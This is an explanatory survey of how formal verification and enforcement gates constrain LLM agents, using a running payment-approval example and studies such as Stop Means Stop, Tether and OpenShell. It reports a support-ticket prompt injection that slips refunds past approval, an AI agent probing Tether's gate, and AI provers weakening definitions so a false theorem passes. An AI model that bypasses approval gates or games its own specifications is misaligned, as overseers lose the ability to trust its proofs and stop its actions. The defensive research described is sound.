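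Fernandez describes three layers of evidence. In the first, the model checker TLC checked a TLA+ model of the protocol against 11 invariants and four properties about the order of events, and found no violation. With two agents, it checked the 11 invariants in 4,294,930,695 states, which took 10.5 hours. The second layer is 73 signed test vectors, each a fixed input with the output a correct program must give. The third is a "sequence runner" that sends series of requests to the real software to test rules that depend on earlier actions.

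The model checking covers far more situations than the tests, but only the tests check the program itself. Finding no violations in four billion states of the model doesn't make it less likely that a programmer mistyped a threshold in the code.

ACP also provides an example of an incomplete specification. Fernandez found in an experiment that, under version 2.0 of its scoring rules, an agent that did a lot of harmless work in one area could have its requests refused in an unrelated one. The verified properties that the paper names don't rule this out. One of them, for example, is that the same request with the same history always gets the same decision. Version 3.0 corrects the fault, but the heading of the paper's appendix on formal verification still names version 2.0, so users of the newer rules should check which results apply to them.

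Developers can also compare a model with the real program before proving anything about it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. Each translation had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the result. So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, have passed. The work has produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Developers of some verified policy engines also compare program and model on random inputs. AgentThread makes a more targeted comparison by replaying counterexamples on real software.

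### Monitors taken from the proof

A program can still be compared with its model after testing ends and the program goes into use. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, does this for machines such as cars and robots. Nobody can prove that a real road or motor matches its equations, so ModelPlex generates a monitor that checks whether the machine's behavior so far fits the model.

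The developers begin by proving that no run of the model breaks the safety rule. ModelPlex then derives a condition on two consecutive states, s and s′:

could the model have moved from s to s′ in one step?

The result is a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly and a proof that the model allows every change that satisfies the formula.

This monitor can catch some bugs earlier than one that checks the safety rule directly. Suppose a bug in the firm's program puts an unapproved $1,200 payment in the queue. A monitor for Paid ⊆ Approved reports nothing yet, because the bank hasn't paid. The monitor taken from the queue model reports the bug immediately, because no step of the model adds an unapproved pair to Queue. The firm can then stop the payment.

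If the run started in one of the model's starting states and the monitor has reported nothing, the run so far is a run of the model. Every rule that the developers have proved for all the model's states, including rules the monitor never evaluates, has therefore held in every state so far. This is the induction rule again, except that the monitor checks each step as it happens instead of the developers proving all steps in advance.

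A runtime monitor's conclusion depends on a complete and accurate record, and a lack of alarms so far doesn't show that the next step will fit the model. ModelPlex can check a controller's decision before the machine carries it out, and switch to a safe fallback, such as braking, if the decision doesn't fit the model. A system that does nothing also fits the model, so the monitor can't establish that a payment will eventually happen.

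An alarm shows that the proof no longer covers this run, though the system may not have broken the safety rule. If Alder Paper returns the $120 and the program removes the payment from Paid, the monitor will raise an alarm because the model has no step for refunds. The refund is harmless, but the developers need to extend the model and prove the rule again.

For LLM agents, such a monitor only has to check the ordinary software around the language model. The payment model allows the buying agent to request anything, so none of its requests can trigger an alarm. The surrounding software can depart from the payment model, but its steps are much easier to record.

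### Approval steps that do not stop an action

The payment model assumes that a rejected payment never happens. Developers often rely on an agent framework to ensure this. An agent framework is a library that runs an agent's steps and provides functions for requesting approval, canceling a run or setting a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs instead of language models, so the results reflect only the frameworks' behavior.

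| What a user would expect | What happened instead | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens while approval is pending | An action on a parallel branch went ahead | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
| Resuming a run doesn't repeat finished work | An action from before the pause happened twice | Both versions of LangGraph |
| Nothing happens after cancellation | A tool completed its action after the user had seen the run stop | All six, for some types of tool |
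| Nothing happens after a timeout | An action took effect after the program had reported the timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI asks for a person's review only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the approval test. CrewAI's timeouts fail differently. The user has to wait past the deadline, and the action still takes effect.

The approval failure matters most because it can make a rejection useless. Suppose an agent's workflow starts an approval request on one branch and the payment on another. The framework pauses only the first branch, so the payment goes through before the user clicks "reject".

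Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions on a parallel branch that were due in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 363 actions after the approval on the same branch did. So a payment placed directly after the approval is protected as expected, but it is dangerous to assume that the pause applies to the whole run.

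Khan then repeated the LangGraph test with four language models on three tasks. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the risky action happened during the pause. The workflow in these runs had the approval on one branch and the action on another, so the action went ahead every time the model issued the risky call together with a harmless one. The total of 215 therefore mainly measures how often the models combine calls. This ranged from none of 300 runs for DeepSeek to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o. Khan had chosen the three tasks because they tend to produce this combination. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, none of the 71 batches of calls that included a risky action also included a harmless lookup.

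An attacker who hides an instruction in a support ticket can make a language model more likely to request a refund alongside harmless lookups. GPT-4o did so in 95 of 100 runs with such an instruction, compared with 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Whenever a model combined the requests this way, the refund went through before anyone could reject it.

### Four checks on a repair

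Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before it takes effect. It blocks an action if the user has canceled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if the user has rejected it. If an action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until someone decides. With SoundGate in place, no risky action got through in any of the 1,200 runs. This protection works only if every action goes through SoundGate and the surrounding software correctly marks which ones need approval.

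Khan checked the gate with four tools:

| Tool | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, a prover for Rust code | A model of the gate that handles one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
| TLC | A model with simultaneous requests, in every order, for up to four runs and three actions | 74,805,201 states without a violation |
| TLA+ Proof System | The same model for any number of runs and actions | All 68 proof obligations proved |
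| Loom, which tries every order in which threads can take turns | The real Rust code, with two threads | Three scenarios without a failure |

Only Loom examined the program that people would install. To check that program against the model, Khan ran both on the same random sequences of operations and compared their responses and internal states after each operation. The program and the model matched on all 12 million operations. Khan also tried all 14,580 combinations of state and operation in a smaller version with two runs and two actions, and found no differences.

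Khan uses the 3/n rule to put the rate of disagreement below 0.000025% per operation. But operations in the same sequence are not independent, so it is safer to apply the rule to the 200,000 sequences, which gives an upper limit of 0.0015% per sequence.

A comparison that finds no differences is more convincing if it can detect errors, so Khan deliberately put five errors into the gate, such as swapping "release" and "reject". The exhaustive comparison caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which matters only if someone cancels a run at the same moment as someone else approves an action.

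Khan also writes that the stricter methods found two real defects that testing had missed:

- An action was waiting for approval, and the agent's software submitted it again, marked as needing none. The gate released it but left the old request waiting. If the user then approved that request, the gate released the action a second time. In the payment system, Alder Paper would get $120 twice.
- A rejection arrived after the gate had already released the action. The gate recorded the action as both released and rejected, so its records would have listed a completed payment as one the user had stopped.

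However, a randomized test found the first defect, which ordinary tests had missed. TLC found the second, and Verus flagged the same step. Elsewhere in the paper, Khan names a different pair of defects, one involving actions with the same label in different runs and the other involving the order of a cleanup step. The record-keeping defect is still good evidence for model checking, because it occurs only when events happen in an unusual order, and it produces a contradiction in the gate's records that a test of the gate's responses could easily miss.

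### Proofs that AI agents write

Proofs about real code used to be rare because they took so much work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4's specification alone took experts years of work. Such proofs now take much less work because of AI agents.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest project so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs cover every input below 64 MB for 239 of OSS-Fuzz's test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs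 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They establish that each program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines for the prover Rocq. No one could read that much, but no one needs to, because Rocq checks every line and rejects any false step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is why proof writing suits language models.

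The specifications came from existing tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted each test into a formal statement that Claude then had to prove, so Claude could not choose an easier one. The proof attempts also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

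A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. If the payments agent used one of these libraries to read invoices, and the library turned $120 into $1,200 without crashing, the theorem would still hold. So the project also includes some proofs that results are correct, such as a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published standard.

Proving the compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base, but it ties the result to one type of processor. Anthropic's proofs use a mathematical model of RISC-V. Most servers run on other designs, and compiling for those produces a different program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first complete proof for a Linux program on x86, which is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model.

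When an AI agent writes the specification as well as the proof, the checker offers much less protection. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a language model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports a related problem in a collection of AI-written mathematics papers from OpenAI, where about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem that the paper claimed.

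In the payment system, an agent could weaken the rule without changing its wording. If the agent has to prove Paid ⊆ Approved and may write the definitions, it could define Approved as every pair that the user has approved or that the buying agent has requested. The prover would still accept the theorem, but a thief's invoice would count as approved. The firm therefore has to lock the definitions along with the rule. It should also run the final check on its own copy of both, as *TLAPS-Bench* does to stop agents from assuming FALSE.

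The model needs the same protection. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a TLA+ model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Leading language models nearly always wrote valid TLA+, but their output scored only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Researchers are also using language models to write protocol models for Tamarin, as in MASTA. Tamarin can check a proof about such a model, but someone still has to compare the model with the protocol.

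Developers who use AI for proofs have started to organize their work around this. Vaughan (2026) describes a project in which the agent wrote all the code and proofs for security software, while a person gave direction and compared the specifications with published standards. The programs also had to reproduce official test results and exchange data with existing software such as OpenSSL, and the agent could not alter either the results or that software. With *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft, a team agrees on what the software should do before an agent writes the program and a proof that Verus checks.

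This review takes time. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalize a proof, people had to compare every definition and theorem statement with the original paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this was harder than writing the proofs. Most of the effort went into revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them.

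## Checks that block messages, and proofs about those checks

A monitor that only reports can show that a run has broken a rule or has not broken it so far. A gate can establish more because it can block messages. As the payment proof showed, if every payment must go through a program that refuses unapproved ones, Paid ⊆ Approved holds in every run, whatever the agents write.

This conclusion needs four premises:

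- Every payment goes through the gate.
- The gate applies the rule correctly.
- The gate's list of approvals is true.
- Nothing relevant changes between the gate's check and the payment.

Clean simulated runs are poor evidence for these premises. If no agent tries to make an unapproved payment, a run looks the same whether the gate works, is broken or is missing.

### Keeping every payment behind the gate

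In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called this kind of gate a "reference monitor". Programs must be unable to bypass or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

The payments agent may ignore an instruction to consult the gate, so the usual solution is to give the bank password only to the gate. If the agent reaches the bank by another route, the bank will refuse its payment. OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in sandboxes (isolated environments with limited access to files and networks), uses this approach. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor program keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and inserts them only after a request has passed its checks.

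The approval functions in agent frameworks often fail to meet this premise. Khan, for example, found in tests that an action on a parallel branch could go ahead while the user was still deciding. An old copy of the bank password in a configuration file would also let a payment bypass the gate. The gate's log would not include such a payment, so the firm would have to compare the log with the bank's statement to find it.

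If an agent can write to the list of approvals, or if the gate accepts an agent's claim that the user approved something, the premise of true data no longer holds, and the gate applies the right rule to a forged record.

### Changes after the check

Suppose the user approves $1,200 for Alder Paper, the gate confirms the approval, and the user withdraws it just before the money leaves. The approval was valid when the gate checked it, but the firm still makes an unapproved payment. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

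In a separate study from AgentThread, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well different gates handle such races. They used 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone a role. In most trials, a second program changed the data after the agent read it but before the agent's action took effect. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new audit entry, didn't affect its safety.

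They compared three kinds of guard, each of which checks one thing at the moment of writing:

| Guard | It blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Trials that ended safely with the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch guard | anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | the record the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | the conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

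None of the three designs allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted trials each. The study also tested a more familiar design, in which the program reads the record, checks it and then writes in a separate step. This allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as no check at all. Harmful changes made up five of the eleven test conditions, also 45.5%, so the separate check apparently never prevented an unsafe write. The experimenters had made every change happen between the check and the write. In normal use few changes would happen then, but an attacker might be able to time one.

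The guards in the table work because the database checks the condition and writes the result as a single operation. A payment gate can't do this if the money is at an outside bank. The firm could instead have the gate mark an approval as used before it calls the bank, and refuse any later request to withdraw that approval.

The predicate guard blocks the smallest amount of legitimate work, but only if the developers have listed every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that the guard's conditions didn't cover, and the guard blocked none of them. Conditions that depend on other records are easy to miss. Suppose the firm has a monthly budget of $2,000, and two agents each request an approved payment of $1,200 at the same time. Each request passes the budget check because neither payment has gone through yet.

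A database can prevent this error by running transactions in "serializable" mode, which guarantees the same result as running them one after another. In the experiment, this mode completed as many tasks safely as the predicate guard. Its median time was 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the guard, but a language model may take seconds to answer, so the difference hardly matters.

The version guard also showed why a gate shouldn't take its data from the agent. When the guard compared the record with a version number in the agent's own request, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the surrounding software kept track of which version the agent had read, the guard allowed none. In 43.7% of its requests, one small language model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number matched the changed record's new version, so the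 guard let the write through.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if its only power is to halt the system before a forbidden action. He showed that they are all safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor knows only the current run up to the next action, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs.
2. To enforce a rule, it has to halt every run that would break it, and it has to do so after finitely many actions.
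3. It would also halt any other run that begins with the same actions. If it is never to halt an acceptable run, no acceptable run may begin that way.

A rule is a safety property if every violation starts with a bad prefix, meaning a finite sequence of messages that no later messages can fix. A gate that can only halt can enforce only safety properties, so it cannot enforce "the firm eventually pays every approved bill" or full noninterference.

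A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can detect that a request has gone unanswered for more than 60 seconds, but it can't prevent this by halting the agents, because time still passes. David Basin and colleagues later extended the theory to distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the payment system, the gate can prevent the call to the bank, but once the bank has the request, the gate can only observe the result.

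When a gate can't enforce a rule, developers can often replace the rule with a stricter one that the gate can enforce. For example, no gate can determine from one run whether the firm's price limit influenced a message to a supplier. But a gate can block all messages to suppliers from an agent that has read the limit. This prevents the leak, though it also blocks messages that the limit didn't influence.

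Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended Schneider's analysis to monitors that can drop, delay or add actions as well as halt the system, which they called edit automata. Suppose the firm requires that every payment eventually has an entry in its accounts. This isn't a safety property, because the agent can always add a missing entry later. A monitor that can only halt has to either let the payment through, though the entry may never come, or refuse a payment that might have been fine. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the entry, then release both.

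This only works if the agent can write the entry before the payment goes through. If the entry needs the bank's transaction number, the agent and the gate will wait for each other forever. Another problem arises if the agent always starts a new payment before recording the last one. Every payment then eventually gets its entry, but there is never a moment when every payment made so far has one. An edit automaton that must keep the actions in order, and may release them only when everything released so far complies, would hold them forever.

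The gate could also write the missing entry itself, because the payee and amount determine its contents. It couldn't negotiate a price or find a cheaper supplier this way. A gate can prevent a harmful action but can't make the agent complete its task, as the failed deliveries in Kekatos and colleagues' simulated missions showed. Blocking can also leave a task half finished. If the agent has ordered the goods and the gate then refuses the payment, Paid ⊆ Approved holds, but the firm still owes the supplier.

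### Tether's proofs about policies

A call to "pay" Alder Paper $120 shows the gate what the agent wants to do. Many agents instead type commands into a computer's terminal, and a command that starts a Python script reveals little about which files the script will read or which sites it will contact. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, solve this by running the command first and deciding afterwards whether to keep the result:

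1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file.
3. From these calls it infers a sequence of simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". There are 11 kinds.
4. A policy written in Lean allows or refuses the actions. If it allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the held requests. Otherwise it discards them.

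The policy gives each file f a label σ(f), on a scale from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. In a simplified version, copying f to g gives g the label σ(f), and the policy allows an upload of f only if σ(f) is Public. Suppose an agent uploads a public delivery report, then copies the firm's price limits into the report and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second, because copying in the price limits made the report Sensitive. Tether would still refuse the second upload if the price limits had passed through ten temporary files before reaching the report.

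The agent also has a label. When the agent reads f, its label becomes the stricter of its old label and σ(f), because anything it writes afterward may contain what it has read.

Tether's users can prove that a policy keeps an invariant however long the agent runs. Write exec(S, a) for the state after a sequence of allowed actions a from the starting state S. The theorem has the form:

for every finite sequence a, exec(S, a) is not a bad state.

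Suppose a state is bad if the agent's label is Secret. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, the agent's label is at most Sensitive.
- Only two actions can raise it, reading a file and receiving data from the network.
- The policy refuses both if the data is Secret.
- The stricter of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive.

So the agent's label never becomes Secret. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy in their experiments. They used a language model to write the proofs, and Lean checked them. They also proved that adding a permissive rule can never override a refusal, and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

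Lean runs the same policy that the proofs describe, so no separate program could differ from the proved version. The guarantee still depends on a large trusted base, including the operating system's kernel, the software that traces system calls, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

The trusted base also includes the unproved step that infers actions from system calls. If Tether fails to detect that a program has copied a Sensitive file, the copy stays Public and the policy allows the upload, even though the theorem is still true. System calls don't generally show exactly where data goes inside a program, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

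Sistla and colleagues tested this step by generating random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. A script carried out each chain using various methods, such as ordinary copy commands or direct transfers inside the kernel. They then compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also asked an AI agent to get past the gate. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed the gaps it found. The final result is encouraging, but it comes from ten tasks in a simple artificial environment.

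### What "in scope" leaves out

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of software tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command.

| Gate | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | False alarms, out of 1,590 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
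| Auto Mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether's false alarm rate was 2.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena. These figures cover only runs that the researchers classed as in scope, meaning that Tether could trace every action and had a model of what it did. They left out:

- runs that they couldn't replay, for instance because they had no substitute for an outside service;
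- runs with programs that keep working in the background after a command ends, or with database operations;
- attacks that are harmful only because of the content, such as a bad change to a file that the agent was allowed to edit.

The tests in the table exclude many runs. According to the paper, 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require someone to understand the content. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background programs and databases. The paper doesn't make clear what totals these percentages refer to. If they are percentages of all the runs that the researchers could replay, the tests covered roughly a third of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% of LinuxArena.

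Tether can refuse all background programs and database connections, and Sistla and colleagues count the excluded runs that use them as runs Tether can intercept. But an agent that maintains a company's software often has to use a database, so refusing them all would also stop a lot of ordinary work.

The 100% also follows partly from the definition, because the paper excludes attacks that break no rule about where data may go or which files may change, and such a policy would necessarily miss those. Tether's inference still worked on 344 recorded attacks. Auto Mode missed some of the same attacks, particularly when a script hid what a command would do.

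The false alarm rates may be higher on new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using benchmark runs. But they consider most of the alarms reasonable. In 50 of the 74 cases, the agent had changed a protected file without being asked to. In 17 others, a broad search had opened confidential files that the agent may not have needed.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. With one attack in every 1,000 runs and a false alarm rate of 4.7%, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for each attack. Reviewers may then start approving requests without reading them.

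### A containment query in OpenShell

A long-running agent may often ask for new permissions, and a person who reviews each request can easily overlook one that allows too much. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents a prover for OpenShell that checks whether a permission change keeps the agent's new policy inside an outer boundary set by an operator. The prover uses Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true.

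This is a question of containment. Let x be a possible request, with fields such as the program, the server, the method and the path. The prover asks Z3 for an x that satisfies:

candidate_allows(x) and not maximum_allows(x).

If no such x exists, everything the candidate policy allows is also within the maximum. If one exists, Z3 returns it as a counterexample.

For example, suppose the payment firm's buying agent uses an accounting service, where GET requests read data and POST requests write it. The firm's maximum policy and the agent's proposed policy are:

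| | GET | POST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | any path under /invoices/ | any path under /invoices/drafts/ |
| Candidate | any path under /invoices/ | any path under /invoices/ |

Any counterexample must be a POST request, because the two policies allow the same GET requests, and its path must be under /invoices/ but not under /invoices/drafts/. Such paths exist, so Z3 might return "POST /invoices/final/17". The agent could use that permission to alter a final invoice, so the firm should reject the policy change or have a person review it.

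If the agent instead asks to write only under /invoices/drafts/alder/, the formula has no solution, because every such path is also under /invoices/drafts/. The firm can then approve the change automatically. The answer covers every possible path, which testing sample requests could not do.

The solver can check only the parts of a policy that its description covers. An early prototype of the containment check didn't model rules that deny particular requests, or limits on individual MCP tools. It did not approve any policy that used them, which was inconvenient but safe. If it had ignored them, it might have reported that a policy was contained when it wasn't.

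Containment also applies to each request separately. If the agent's policy allows it to read the price limits and to write to a supplier, and both permissions are inside the maximum, the prover would approve the policy. The agent could still use the two permissions together to leak the limits. Tether's labels address this problem.

OpenShell is moving to Cedar, an established policy language. One reason Raman (2026) gives in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* is that policy comparison in Cedar is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether one policy allows more than another. Cedar also offers a path to temporal policies, which depend on earlier events.

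### Proofs about the monitor itself

A correct policy doesn't help if the program that evaluates it has a bug. Checking "no payment before approval" is simple, but a monitor for rules with time limits and many variables has to determine which past events to keep and when to discard them. If it discards an approval too early, it raises a false alarm.

The developers of VeriMon, one of the three engines that checked the STAC attacks, proved in Isabelle that its algorithm handles such cases correctly. The logic defines which values break the rule at each point in a complete trace, while the algorithm reads events one at a time and keeps only part of the history. The proof shows that for every supported formula and every trace, the algorithm reports exactly the violations that the logic defines.

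Isabelle can turn the verified algorithm into a working program. The developers ran this program on random formulas and logs alongside two unverified monitors, and found cases where the others gave different answers. The theorem doesn't cover the compiler or the parts of the program that read the formula and the log file.

NASA uses Copilot to monitor experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a monitor in a high-level language, and Copilot turns it into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the C program behaves like the original. Proving the whole compiler correct would have covered all monitors at once, but it would have taken much more work. CopilotVerifier took just under a year to finish.

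The proof has to show that if both versions receive the same inputs, they raise the same alarms with the same values at every step, and that neither crashes unless the other does. It does this through a bisimulation, a relation R between the states of the two programs. Write m for a state of the original monitor and c for a state of the C program:

- R holds between the two starting states.
- If R(m, c) holds and both programs receive the same input, they raise the same alarms, and R holds again between their next states.

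By induction, the programs then match for as long as they run.

Scott and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, and turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. In the original, the temperatures form an endless sequence that begins with five values of 19.5. The C program can't store that, so it keeps five numbers and a counter that marks the oldest. The relation R requires these five numbers, read from the oldest onward, to equal the five values the original would average at that step.

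Suppose the first reading is 38.2°C. The C program overwrites the oldest 19.5 and moves the counter forward. The original moves one place along its sequence, dropping the first 19.5 and including 38.2. Both now hold four values of 19.5 and one of 38.2. The average is about 23.2, so both turn the heating off. CopilotVerifier proves that the two match in this way for every possible reading and every position of the counter, using a solver for the individual cases.

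CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, the C code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor with this bug could raise a false alarm or miss a real one, even if its specification were correct.

The comparison uses an intermediate form of the C program, so it doesn't cover the final step to machine code. Scott and colleagues distinguish this kind of verification from validation, which means determining whether the monitor checks the property people wanted. If an engineer types 81 instead of 18, CopilotVerifier will still prove that the C program turns on the heating below 81°C.

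### Certificates for completed runs

A firm may also have to convince an auditor that an agent stayed within its permissions. For this, *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines a gate with a signed record. A "contract" sets out what the agent may do and for how long. One program, the Gateway, allows or denies each action. A second, the Effector, carries out allowed actions, and a third, the Recorder, keeps the log. Afterwards, a validator checks five invariants and issues a certificate only if all hold.

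| What the validator checks in the record | What this should guarantee about the run |
|---|---|
| A valid, unrevoked contract authorized the run before anything took effect | No action took effect without authorization |
| Each effect refers to an earlier Gateway approval that covers it | Every action stayed within its approved scope |
| No effect follows a denial on the same branch | A denied request changed nothing |
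| Each record has a valid signature and contains the hash of the record before it | Nobody altered the history |
| The inputs saved for replay match their recorded hashes | Replaying the run gives the same result |

The left column concerns the record and the right column concerns what really happened. Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often an attacker can make them differ. With the cryptographic terms combined, the probability that a run passes all five checks but breaks a guarantee is at most:

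ε_crypto + ε_trace + ε_inputs + ε_clock.

The bound's terms are the probabilities that the attacker breaks the cryptography, that something takes effect without a record, that the run depends on an undeclared input, and that the Recorder's clock runs backward. The bound assumes that the attacker hasn't stolen the Gateway's or the Recorder's keys.

Good cryptography makes the first term negligible, but the other three depend on how the firm runs its system, and the paper doesn't measure them. If one run in 1,000 contains an unrecorded payment, the bound can't be lower than 0.1%, however strong the signatures are. An attacker who finds an old bank password can make an unrecorded payment every time, and the remaining records will still pass validation.

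Rhodes and Kang therefore prove separately when the record is complete. Every change has a record if the Effector alone holds the credentials to make changes, if it must get a signed receipt from the Recorder before each one, and if the Recorder's key is safe. This replaces the vague requirement that the log be complete with one that an administrator can check by finding out who holds the credentials. However, the log may also contain changes that failed, such as a payment, because the receipt comes before the change.

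They also claim, as a theorem, that all five invariants are necessary. For each of the first four, they describe a system that passes the other checks but breaks the corresponding guarantee. For the fifth, their example passes all five checks but still can't be replayed correctly, because it depends on an undeclared input. This shows that the fifth check isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that the check is necessary.

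Rhodes and Kang also built a prototype and ran 10,000 trials with altered records and 10,000 with actions that had skipped the Gateway. The validator rejected every attempt. Rhodes and Kang say this follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works. The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. A certificate shows only that the agent kept to its contract, so if the contract allows a harmful payment, the validator will certify it.
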